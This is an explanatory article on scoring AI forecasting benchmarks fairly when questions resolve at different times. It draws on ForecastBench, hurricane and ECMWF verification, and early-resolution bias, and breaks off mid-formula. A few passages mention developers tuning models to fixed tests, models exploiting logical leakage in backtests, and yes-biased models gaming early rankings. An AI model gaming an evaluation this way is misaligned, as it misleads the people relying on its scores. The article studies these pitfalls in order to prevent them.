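# How to benchmark language model forecasters fairly when questions resolve at different times

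## What does it mean to score a forecast, and why do resolution dates matter?

A forecasting benchmark for language models is a standard test of how well they predict real events. Its organisers collect questions on topics such as elections, wars, share prices and sports records, ask each model for a probability, and later compare the probabilities with what happened. Unlike the answers to most AI tests, which are known before the test begins, these become known over days, months and years. Companies release new models and retire old ones in the meantime, so two models on the same leaderboard have often been scored on different questions.

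A *question* asks whether a stated event will happen, in wording precise enough that someone can later answer yes or no. The *forecast date* is the day the forecaster commits to a probability, and the forecaster should have no information from after that date. *Resolution* means both the moment the outcome is settled and the outcome itself, so a question can resolve on 3 March or resolve to "no". The *horizon*, which weather forecasters call the lead time, is the time from forecast date to resolution. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger quote two questions with the forecast date 28 September 2025. One asks whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record on 28 October, a horizon of 30 days. The other asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and its exact horizon won't be known until it resolves.

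Below, "resolution" means the settling of a question. Meteorologists use the word differently. In the glossary of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, it means the ability to sort events into groups that have different outcomes. For example, forecasts have resolution in this sense if it rains on most of the days given an 80% chance and on few of the days given a 10% chance. "Discrimination" means how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not, and "Murphy's resolution term" means the component of the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy named resolution.

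### Two scores for one forecast

The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a model gives an event a 70% probability, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. A benchmark averages these scores over its questions.

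Some sites report Brier scores twice as large as the ones here because they use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no". *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) confirms algebraically that this doubles the score for a two-way question. Scores on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, therefore range from 0 to 2, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A score of 0.2 on a yes-or-no question there equals 0.1 here.

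The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. A perfect score is zero. The logarithmic score separates forecasts near certainty much more than the Brier score does. If one forecaster gives 1% to an event that happens and another gives 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave 0% scores minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast afterwards. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes this happening in the football prediction tournaments of the mathematics department at York, which switched to the logarithmic score after 2014. Some players put all their probability on one outcome in the last matches and finished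 on minus infinity.

On a question with three possible results, such as win, draw or loss, the Brier score can rank a forecaster who gave the actual result 50% ahead of one who gave it 55%, because the score also depends on how each of them spread the remaining probability. This can't happen on yes-or-no questions, where all the remaining probability goes to the other result.

Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let p be the true probability of the event and f the forecast. The forecaster scores (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p, so:

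expected score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only f, and the first term is zero exactly when f equals p. The second term remains even for someone who knows the true probability. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, so even a perfect forecaster scores worse on some questions than on others. This term causes much of the difficulty in comparing average scores.

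Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Under absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so they expect a better score if they exaggerate. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, introduced the Brier Index, a friendlier scale from 0 to 100, and at first described it as strictly proper. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score, so answering 50% to everything earns 50. After readers objected, the institute added a correction on 5 March to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), because on a single question the index is just 100 × (1 − absolute error). The flaw has little practical effect. The institute averages the Brier scores before converting them, so the order of the leaderboard does not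 change, and with ten independent questions the best strategy is already very close to reporting what you believe.

Prizes can also weaken a proper score's incentive to forecast honestly, because, as MacKay points out, that incentive is guaranteed only when the reward is proportional to the score. If only first place counts, a forecaster in third place with a few matches left does better by gambling on extreme probabilities. MacKay suggests collecting every forecast in advance, but a benchmark that runs for years can do this only one round at a time.

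Even under a proper score, a single outcome is very weak evidence about a probability. An event with a 70% forecast should fail to happen three times in ten, so one failure doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. MacKay's analysis of luck and skill gives a sense of how small the differences are. If events are really coin tosses, a forecaster who puts them at 60% scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, while a rival who correctly says 50% always scores 0.25. On any one question, the worse forecaster has an even chance of getting the better score. The mistake shows up only in the long-run average, 0.26 against 0.25, so detecting it takes many resolved questions.

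### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a good running example because nearly all the problems of scoring questions that resolve at different times have come up in it, and its data and code are public. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out the original design in *ForecastBench*. The benchmark holds a forecasting round every two weeks, releasing one set of questions with all forecasts due by the same date. At launch a round had 1,000 questions. Half were combination questions, which pair two ordinary questions and ask for the probability of each of the four possible outcomes of the pair. Since a relaunch in 2025, a round has had 500 questions, 250 of each of two types.

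Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative) and include a crowd price. Each needs one forecast of whether the event will happen. A program generates dataset questions by filling in a template from a regularly updated data series, such as conflict records, economic statistics, share prices or Wikipedia tables. A typical one asks whether a statistic will be higher on a certain date than it is now. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight horizons (7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days), so a round of 500 questions, half of each type, can require 2,250 forecasts. The dataset questions from the round of 28 September 2025 began to resolve a week later, and the last will resolve in September 2035.

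Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that ForecastBench draws its questions ten days before forecasts are due and publishes them at midnight, giving teams 24 hours to answer. According to Karger and colleagues, the short window leaves teams less time to game the system, while the ten days give human participants time to complete a survey on some of the same questions. Each night ForecastBench gathers the latest outcomes and data values and recalculates the leaderboard. A forecaster's overall score is the plain average of its market score and its dataset score.

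There is more than one leaderboard. The baseline board is for models as they come, without tools or crowd prices. The tournament board is open to outside teams, who may add whatever they like: web search, several models working together, market prices. A new entry waits 50 days before it joins the tournament board, because the institute found that it needs about that much data to place a model reliably. In the meantime a preliminary board ranks the entry on dataset questions alone, once 225 of them have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, that usually takes about ten days. Early placings can shift. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models stood above the median forecast of the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. By mid-April three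 of the four had dropped below it as more questions resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts the episode down to noise in a small sample. (Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the reversal itself is plain from the board.)

ForecastBench is a *live benchmark*, meaning that nobody knows the outcomes when the models make their forecasts. A *backtest* instead uses questions that have already resolved, and the model should have only information from before the forecast date. A backtest gives results the same day, and every model can answer the same questions, which would remove most of the comparison problem. Karger and colleagues rejected it because each new model has a later training cutoff, the date its training data should end, so more past questions become unusable. They add that stated cutoffs can be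 wrong, and that developers have a financial incentive to score well and can tune a model to a fixed test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that backtest results are hard to trust because information from after the forecast date can reach a model in many ways. A live benchmark avoids most of these problems, but its results are only available once the questions resolve.

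### Three entries, one program

Suppose a team submits the same program to a live benchmark under three names, on three different dates. Each entry answers one round of 250 questions, all of the form "will this event have happened by the end of the horizon?" The chance of a yes grows with the wait: 10% at 7 days, 20% at 30, 30% at 90, 40% at 180 and 50% at 365. The program knows these chances and reports them exactly, so no forecaster without inside knowledge could do better. Its expected Brier score at each horizon is the leftover term p(1 − p), which gives 0.09, 0.16, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25. On 1 December 2026, luck aside, the leaderboard looks like this:

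| Entry | Forecast date | Horizons resolved so far (days) | Average chance of a yes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 October 2025 | 7, 30, 90, 180, 365 | 30% | 0.190 |
| B | 1 August 2026 | 7, 30, 90 | 20% | 0.153 |
| C | 1 October 2026 | 7, 30 | 15% | 0.125 |

C's error is a third lower than A's, even though they are the same program. A's error is higher only because A has been around long enough for its hard questions to resolve. By October 2027, B's and C's errors will also have risen to 0.190, without a change to any of their forecasts. Anyone who plotted the three scores by entry date would wrongly conclude that AI forecasting had steadily improved.

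Real leaderboards show the same effect, though less cleanly. Conference slides by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), also titled *ForecastBench*, give results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on two overlapping question sets with the same prompt and horizons. On the 200 questions that human participants also answered, it scored 0.138 on dataset questions and 0.107 on market questions. On the full set of 1,000, which includes combination questions, it scored 0.169 and 0.078. Changing the question set made its score worse on dataset questions and better on market questions. The overall scores, 0.122 and 0.123, were nearly equal only because these shifts cancelled.

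The gap in which questions were answered is wider still between humans and models. ForecastBench's superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 57 resolved market questions behind their score in August 2026, all from that single round, against as many as 3,076 questions from 33 rounds for the AI entries. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's model and the leading AI entry when Bastani and colleagues wrote, shared no questions with the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues explain that raw Brier averages worked while everybody answered the same questions, and stopped working when the sets began to differ. The institute now uses difficulty adjustment, which corrects each score for how hard the questions were.

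That correction deals with only part of the problem. Some questions will not resolve for years, and benchmark organisers must either leave them out or score them against a stand-in such as the current market price. Every average depends on the period it covers and on how much weight each question, horizon and question type gets. The base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen, differs between question sets, so a Brier score of 0.10 may be excellent on one set and worse than a constant guess on another. A skill score, which measures a forecaster against a simple reference forecast, only partly corrects for this. In a backtest, the model's training data may already include the outcomes. A single average may not show whether a forecaster's weakness lies in calibration (whether events given 70% happen about 70% of the time) or in discrimination. If few questions have resolved,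 a lead of 0.01 may be due to chance.

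## How do weather services compare forecasts made for different days?

Weather services faced this problem long before anyone scored a language model. Tomorrow's weather is easier to forecast than next week's, some storms are easier to forecast than others, and new models appear partway through the record. The services handle these differences mostly through strict rules about which forecasts may go into the same average.

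Each weather forecast has an *initial time*, the moment its information ends, and a *valid time*, the moment it describes. The gap between them is the lead time, or horizon. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone (the family of storms that includes hurricanes) in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's position and strongest wind 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead. Hurricane Melissa was approaching Jamaica on 28 October 2025, and on this schedule the centre had forecast its noon position that day eight times, first from five days ahead and last from 12 hours ahead. Those eight forecasts have the same valid time but different initial times.

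The centre always averages a season's forecasts separately for each lead time, such as 12 or 24 hours. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the position errors for the 2025 Atlantic season in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The table leaves out 36 and 60 hours, and CLIPER5 is a simple baseline explained below.

| Lead time (hours) | Forecasts scored | Official error | CLIPER5 error | Official error, 2020–24 |
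|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 215 | 20.1 | 41.5 | 23.0 |
| 24 | 191 | 32.6 | 89.2 | 34.3 |
| 48 | 148 | 53.4 | 190.6 | 58.7 |
| 72 | 111 | 85.2 | 293.6 | 89.8 |
| 96 | 83 | 110.5 | 381.4 | 128.7 |
| 120 | 64 | 162.0 | 438.5 | 185.4 |

Pooling all eight lead times gives 1,109 errors with an average of 57 nautical miles. A forecaster exactly as good as the centre would average 26 if its forecasts had come due only at 12 and 24 hours. In the last section, the same effect made entry C look better than it was. Pooling does give a larger sample, as the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research acknowledges, but it biases the result towards the most common kind of case. Here 19% of the errors come from 12-hour forecasts and only 6% from five-day ones. The group advises splitting the sample into sets of similar cases, as long as each set is large enough to give reliable results.

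Lead time also depends on when counting starts. Before 1967 the National Hurricane Center counted from a forecast's release. A "24-hour" forecast built on noon data and released at 4 p.m. was valid at 4 p.m. the next day, 28 hours after the time of its data. The centre now counts from the time of the data, which is noon in this example. For a language model, the equivalent starting point is the forecast date, even if the organisers collect the answers later.

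### Closing the books

The hurricane centre waits until the season ends to score its forecasts officially, so that every forecast that could come due has done so. It then adds the season to its record alongside earlier ones. For 2025, it took its data from the database on 11 February 2026 and published the results on 30 March.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has applied the same idea in its AI Weather Quest, a contest much like an AI benchmark. Teams submit forecasts every week for two windows, 19 to 25 days ahead and 26 to 32 days ahead. ECMWF counted 42 teams in the first competitive year. It scores each window separately, according to its *Evaluation System*. The contest runs in 13-week periods, and a team must submit every week with the same model to appear in the table for a whole period. A team that joins in week five can still appear in the weekly tables,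 but it has to wait for the next period to compete over a full one.

Requiring a forecast every week is fair but rather harsh. A strong new model may wait nearly three months for a full ranking, and a team that misses one week loses its place. The rule also depends on short horizons. A 13-week period can be fully scored about a month after the last submission, while some questions in a single ForecastBench round stay open for ten years.

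### Which forecasts count, and against what truth

The hurricane centre scores a forecast only if the storm was a tropical cyclone at both the initial time and the valid time. Some storms dissipate or become ordinary mid-latitude weather systems before the valid time, so fewer forecasts can be scored at longer lead times. The centre issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 and could score 215 at 12 hours but only 64 at 120 hours.

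Leaving out forecasts for storms that have dissipated is hard to avoid when scoring position, since those storms no longer have one. When scoring wind speed, it means that a forecaster who predicted a strong hurricane for a day by which the storm had vanished is not penalized. Hart (2012), in *The forecasting skill impact of verifying TC dissipation*, restored the missing cases for 2000 to 2009, assuming a wind of 15 knots wherever a storm had dissipated. The average error of the official wind forecasts rose by a few percent at 12 to 36 hours and by 5 to 7% out to 120 hours. Assuming 10 knots instead roughly doubled these increases. Hart points out that the forecasters' advantage over simple statistical methods was already marginal, so a few percent is not negligible. The missing cases are not a random sample, because whether a forecast is dropped depends on what the storm did. Any benchmark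 that discards questions for reasons connected with their outcomes risks the same bias.

The hurricane centre scores its forecasts against the *best track*, a record of each storm's position and strength every six hours. Its analysts compile this after the storm, from all the data. They smooth it deliberately, so even the position at hour zero has an "error" when compared with it. If a well-observed hurricane was wobbling, the best track may place its centre 5 to 10 miles from where it was at that exact hour. Waiting for this record avoids scoring forecasts against provisional data, but it means the hurricane centre scores its own forecasts against a record it wrote. Benchmarks that ask about economic statistics must also choose between provisional and later figures, because agencies revise them.

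The choice of what to check forecasts against can change which weather centre ranks best. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) compares tropical wind forecasts from several centres. ECMWF does not lead for low-level winds two days ahead when each centre checks its forecasts against its own analysis of what happened, but it has the smallest overall error when the forecasts are checked against direct observations. Smoother forecasts look better when checked against smoother analyses, and checking against observations removes much of that advantage.

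### The same storms and the same deadline

The hurricane centre compares two models by scoring both on the same set of forecasts. Meteorologists call this a *homogeneous comparison*, and Cangialosi and colleagues report only this kind of model comparison.

Their results for Google DeepMind's hurricane model show why. On the forecasts common to all the models in the comparison, its average 48-hour position error was 41.4 nautical miles and the centre's was 49.2, a gap of 7.8. But the centre's average error over all 148 of its 48-hour forecasts was 53.4. Comparing that figure with DeepMind's would have given a gap of 12.0, about 50% larger. The DeepMind model was not available at the start of the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms for the centre and every model.

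Each model that starts late or misses forecasts therefore shrinks the sample for all the others. The centre limits this by including only models that were available for at least two-thirds of the season's forecasts at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, where the DeepMind model had missed the first five storms, Cangialosi and colleagues reran the comparison without it, and the official forecasts' standing against the other models did not change notably. Cangialosi and colleagues also compared forecasts across the 2023 to 2025 seasons, but left the DeepMind model out of that comparison.

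Evaluators can give a new model a longer record by running it on past storms. *User-Responsive Diagnostic Forecast Evaluation Approaches* (Brown, Nance and colleagues, 2023) describes how a US programme did this each spring from 2010 to 2014, when the hurricane centre was choosing which experimental models to show its forecasters in the coming season. Each development team ran one fixed version of its model on storms from the previous two or three seasons. The evaluators then compared it with each of the three best existing models, matching forecasts by initial time and lead time. A team could submit a smaller sample, but its model then needed a larger improvement to be accepted. Backtesting is safer here than with language models because a model that solves physical equations contains no record of last year's hurricanes, though its developers may have tuned it on them.

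Matching the cases also makes small differences easier to detect. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the uncertainty ranges around the average wind errors of an experimental model and three established ones overlapped at every lead time, so no model looked clearly better. When the evaluators subtracted one model's errors from another's case by case, the experimental model was significantly better than one rival at almost all lead times and better than a second from 36 to 72 hours, but they still could not distinguish it from the third. Subtraction helps because it removes the error that all the models share on difficult storms.

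Comparing forecasts of the same storms is still unfair if one forecaster has more recent information. In the forecast cycle that begins with noon data (universal time), the hurricane centre publishes at 3 p.m., but the US weather service's global model, the GFS, finishes its noon run at about 4 p.m. The centre calls the GFS a *late* model because forecasters could not have used that run. It creates an *early* version by taking the previous run, from 6 a.m., and shifting the whole forecast track so that its position for noon matches the storm's actual position. The method accepts runs up to 12 hours old. The centre's report concentrates on these early versions, so slow models are at a disadvantage. A language model benchmark would be unfair in the same way if it compared a model's forecast from 1 March with a market price from 8 March, which would reflect another week of news.

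### Separating hard seasons from bad forecasts

A homogeneous comparison can rank models within a season, but it can't show whether forecasters have improved over the past five years, because the storms are different. The hurricane centre measures improvement over time against deliberately simple forecasts. CLIPER5 predicts a storm's track from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, without using information about the state of the atmosphere. Decay-SHIFOR5 does the same for wind speed and lowers the predicted speed over land. Neither method improves from year to year, so when their errors rise, the storms were probably harder to predict.

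The centre's five-day wind forecasts for the Atlantic improved relative to the baseline in 2025, even though their error rose by 50%, from an average of 13.6 knots in the previous five seasons to 20.4 knots. The error of the baseline, Decay-SHIFOR5, rose by 90%, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, because an unusually large share of the forecasts involved storms that strengthened very fast. The centre's error was therefore 46% lower than the baseline's, compared with 32% lower in the previous five seasons. The centre also has an official target for the raw error of its 48-hour wind forecasts, which was 10 knots in 2025. It missed that target by 3.7 knots in a season when its skill was close to a record.

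An easy season can also make forecasters look better than they are. In 2025, official 12-hour position errors in the eastern Pacific were 17% below their five-year average, but the CLIPER5 baseline's errors were 15% below theirs, so most of the gain probably came from storms that were easier to predict. At 72 hours, the official error was 32% lower and the baseline's only 12% lower, which looks like real progress.

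Critics have argued that these baselines measure difficulty poorly, and that the average of several good models would do better. In reply, Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished study by the centre, which found that between 1990 and 2009 CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. The correction therefore works fairly well for short forecasts but poorly for long ones. They add that it is less useful for a small sample, such as a single storm.

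To keep the comparison fair, the centre judges recent forecasts against a CLIPER5 baseline run on the data forecasters had at the time. Running CLIPER5 on the cleaned-up best track instead gives substantially lower errors, because that version benefits from hindsight.

### Progress over decades

For four of its eight headline scores, ECMWF reports how many days ahead its forecasts stay above a fixed standard, rather than how large the error is at a set lead time such as five days. The best known of these scores uses the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, roughly five and a half kilometres up, which traces the large-scale flow of the atmosphere. Anomaly correlation measures how well the predicted departures from normal conditions match the departures that occurred. The score is the lead time at which this correlation falls to 80%, and ECMWF's record of it goes back to 1981.

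Each score has its own threshold, which ECMWF chose to suit the range of days it wants to test. For its main rainfall score the threshold is 45%, and forecasts fall to that level at three to four days ahead. After an upgrade halved the grid spacing of its ensemble (a set of forecasts run side by side to show the range of possible weather), ECMWF reported that its European temperature forecasts at about 1,500 metres had, for the first time, stayed above their 25% threshold for more than ten days. Haiden and colleagues likewise put the lead of machine-learning models over ECMWF's physical model at about a third of a day.

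A result in days is easy to understand and requires no pooling. But the method needs forecasts of the same quantity at many lead times, with skill that declines fairly smoothly. ForecastBench's dataset questions come close, though their horizons jump from 30 to 90 to 180 days, so a crossing point would be a rough estimate. Market questions don't fit because each has a single deadline.

Even a score measured in days rises when the weather is easier to predict. To account for this, ECMWF compares its current forecasts with forecasts for the same periods from an older system that it keeps unchanged. The older system uses the model version that ECMWF retired from daily use in November 2016 and still uses to produce ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather. If both systems improve, the weather was probably more predictable, but if only the current one does, ECMWF can credit its own upgrades.

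Haiden and colleagues compare ECMWF's scores with ERA5's to separate the effects of new versions from those of the weather. ECMWF's rainfall scores began to fall in 2022, but ERA5's fell too, so the likely cause was the weather rather than a fault in the new versions. In the latest period, the average error in the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead dropped to a record low of just under 150 km. Relative to ERA5, the error had been roughly flat for several years, so the record was partly due to storms that were easier to predict. The comparison also shows a clear improvement from an upgrade in November 2024, which Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, call the largest single gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores since 2011.

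Judging an ensemble takes one more step, because ERA5 gives a single forecast and an ensemble gives a spread of possibilities. ECMWF creates a demanding baseline by "dressing" the ERA5 forecast with a bell curve whose centre and width come from ERA5's errors over the previous 30 days.

The reference also has to be similar to the forecasting system it is used to evaluate. When ERA5 replaced an older reconstruction of past weather as the reference, the share of variation in five-day temperature errors that the reference could not explain fell from 20% to 12%. ERA5 will eventually become too old to be a good reference too.

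A benchmark could copy this by entering the same language model in every round, but the model would need fresh information each time. ERA5's forecasting method stays fixed, but its forecasts start from new observations each day. A language model without web search has only its training data, so its forecasts would get worse each year as that data aged, and the questions would seem to be getting harder. Weather forecasting now has a mild form of this problem. Haiden and colleagues find that machine-learning weather models tend to lose some of their lead over physical models unless they are retrained on recent data. A better reference would be a fixed language model that receives the same kind of news summary with each question, provided the company that owns the model doesn't retire it.

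### Where the comparison with weather fails

Hurricanes are a closer comparison than daily temperatures because, like benchmark questions, they come in small numbers. There were 13 Atlantic tropical storms in 2025, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm are nearly the same forecast. The hurricane centre's *Description of Forecast Error File Format* (2005) treats forecasts as fully independent only when they are 30 hours apart, so a storm that lasts a week yields 28 forecasts but the equivalent of only about six independent ones. Still, new storms form every year, and the forecasts always cover the same quantities, position and wind. The centre's public file of individual errors goes back to 1970.

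A question about whether a particular government will fall by June comes up only once, and deciding which other crises are comparable takes judgment. A benchmark also mixes such questions with ones about share prices and swimming records, and no single baseline like CLIPER5 covers them all. Sorting the questions by both topic and horizon soon leaves only a handful in each group. ForecastBench's dataset questions are much closer to weather forecasts because they repeat at fixed horizons, so the rules above apply fairly directly to that half of the benchmark.

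A hurricane forecast may lead people to evacuate, which changes the number of deaths but not the hurricane's track. But a well-publicised probability that a bank will fail could help cause the failure. Benchmark forecasts probably reach too few people to have that effect today, though the prices on large prediction markets might have it.

The difference in when forecasts resolve causes the most practical trouble. A 120-hour weather forecast can be checked after 120 hours, regardless of the outcome. Many judgmental questions ask whether something will happen *by* a date, so they can resolve yes at any time before then but usually can't resolve no until the deadline. If a benchmark groups such questions by how long they took to resolve, the fast group will contain mostly events that happened, and a forecaster who leans towards yes will score well on it. Lead-time groups for these questions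 have to be based on the deadline, which is known on the forecast date. Even then, on any given day, the questions that have resolved before their deadline will mostly have resolved yes.

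## What should happen to questions that have not resolved yet?

The easiest policy is to score the questions that have resolved and ignore the rest for now. This gives a leaderboard within weeks, but the ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions on the same day, all of the form "Will X happen within 100 days?" Each event has a 30% chance of happening, and the ones that happen are spread evenly over the 100 days. One forecaster correctly says 30% for every question, and another says 60%.

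By day 50, 15 of the events have happened, so 15 questions have resolved yes. The other 85 stay open because a question can't resolve no before the deadline. On the resolved questions, the accurate forecaster scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the exaggerator scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The ranking reverses only on day 100, when 30 questions have resolved yes and 70 no, and the accurate forecaster scores 0.21 to the exaggerator's 0.30.

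Real benchmarks keep adding questions, which dilutes the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the benchmark asks one such question a day instead, and both forecasters answer every question from the day they join:

| Days since joining | Yes share of resolved questions | Score for saying 30% | Score for saying 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0.490 | 0.160 |
| 150 | 46% | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| 365 | 34% | 0.225 | 0.293 |
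| Long run | 30% | 0.210 | 0.300 |

After five months the exaggerator is still slightly ahead. The newest entries get the most distorted scores, and a 50-day wait like ForecastBench's would be far too short to prevent this here. The bias can also run the other way. "Will the ceasefire hold until June?" can resolve early only as no, so early scores favor forecasters who gave it a low probability. ForecastBench's dataset questions mostly avoid the problem because they ask about a value on a fixed date, but its market questions don't.

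In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. The forecasts looked too low at every checkpoint until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus, collected in August 2024. Of these, 35 had deadlines after that date, including a question on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of yes outcomes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. That shift is small, but the 35 were only 1.7% of the questions, on a platform that had been running for years. On a new benchmark, a much larger share of the resolved questions would have deadlines still in the future.

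*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that the same bias makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated when a benchmark groups questions by how long they took to resolve.

Forecasters can also exploit early resolution. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) studied sites that weight a forecaster's score by the share of a question's lifetime in which they took part. If a 100-day question resolves yes after 10 days, someone who forecast for those 10 days gets full weight. Forecasters can therefore raise their expected score by starting with a probability that is too high and lowering it later. Sempere and Lawsen found forecasts broadly consistent with this strategy on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office by April 2021. An AI company that wants a good ranking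 in its launch month has a similar reason to prefer a model that is biased towards yes.

### The same fault in backtests

A backtest uses only questions with known answers, so it can have the same selection problem. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026. A model tested in 2025 can use that date to work out that the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been settled yet. It needs no information about her health or her death in 2022. They call this logical leakage.

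Some published datasets include questions whose answers can be inferred from their early resolution. One, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, took questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could only have resolved so early if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions could be answered this way, as could at least 10% in another dataset of questions resolved by August 2024. If a model would otherwise score 0.2 on each question, where lower is better, perfect answers on 3.8% of them would improve its average by about 0.008, and perfect answers on 10% would improve it by 0.02. The larger improvement matches the gap between the superforecasters (0.081) and the best language model (0.101) that Bastani and colleagues reported for ForecastBench in 2025. The models may not have used this shortcut,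 and if they all used it equally, their ranking would not change.

Questions written from old news give away more about their answers. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so a question built from an article tends to resolve yes, and it often contains details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on multiple-choice questions made this way, without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Pairing each question with a similar one that has the opposite answer reduces the yes bias, but the questions remain oddly specific.

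Even careful backtests can be biased towards questions that resolve early. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a forecasting program on questions from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025, chosen partly to maximise the number of resolved questions. That criterion alone would admit questions that had resolved before their deadlines, so the sample avoids the bias only if the deadlines had also passed.

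### Waiting, or filtering by deadline

The safest approach is to wait until every question in a round has closed. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, with 1,499 questions that AI agents wrote around 1 October 2025. They told the agents to write only questions that would resolve between 15 October and 31 December, then resolved all of them in the second half of January. Of these, 29% resolved yes, close to the roughly 30% that is usual on Metaculus.

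Waiting for every question to resolve took three and a half months and excluded all questions with longer horizons. A benchmark that used the same method would not measure forecasting a year ahead, and skill at short horizons may not carry over to longer ones. Waiting for a full ForecastBench round to resolve would delay the results until 2035.

A looser rule applies to each question separately. Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question in a backtest only if every possible resolution could be checked by the time of scoring. Lehmann's filter for live data is nearly the same. It counts a question once its scheduled resolution date has passed, regardless of when the event happened. Under this rule, the question about the palace would have stayed out of the average until September 2026, even though the Taliban took Kabul in 2021. Because the deadline is known on the forecast date,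 the outcome can't affect which questions are included, as it can when the hurricane centre drops forecasts for storms that have vanished.

Ignoring a known answer feels wasteful. On Metaculus the rule discards only 35 of 2,018 questions, but in the 100-question example it leaves none to score on day 50. For a new model, most long-dated questions would be missing for years.

Lehmann's preferred solution is to collect a probability for each period rather than one for the whole span, which recovers much of the information lost while a question is unresolved. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. The Ridgecrest earthquakes of 2019 reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the forecast chance of a quake above 6.7 was under 10%. Nobody can fairly score that forecast before 2038, but if the survey had given a probability for each year, anyone could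 have scored the years to date. Without yearly probabilities, a scorer could assume that the risk is constant, so that a 10% chance over 30 years implies roughly 4% by 2019, but the score would then depend partly on that assumption.

In the 100-question example, forecasters could also give the chance that each event happens by day 50. On day 50 all of these shorter questions resolve, 15 yes and 85 no. A forecaster who correctly said 15% scores 0.128, and one who said 30% scores 0.150, so the accurate forecaster already has the better score. ForecastBench already collects forecasts at up to eight horizons for its dataset questions. Doing the same for market questions would require more forecasts from each entrant, and the crowd price would cover only the final deadline.

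### Scoring against the crowd price

At its launch, ForecastBench avoided the problem by also scoring market questions that had not resolved yet. According to Karger and colleagues, it calculated the squared difference between the model's forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast every night, and replaced this with a score based on the real outcome once the question resolved.

On day 50 of the example, 85 questions are open and about 15 of their events will still happen, so a well-informed crowd will have lowered its forecast from 30% to 15/85, or about 18%. The accurate forecaster scores (0.30 − 0.18)² ≈ 0.015 on each open question, and the exaggerator scores about 0.179. With the 15 resolved questions included, their average scores are 0.086 and 0.176. The accurate forecaster leads by 0.09, the same lead it will have on day 100.

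The reason lies in the formula for the expected Brier score. If the current price q is the true probability, a forecast f has an expected final score of:

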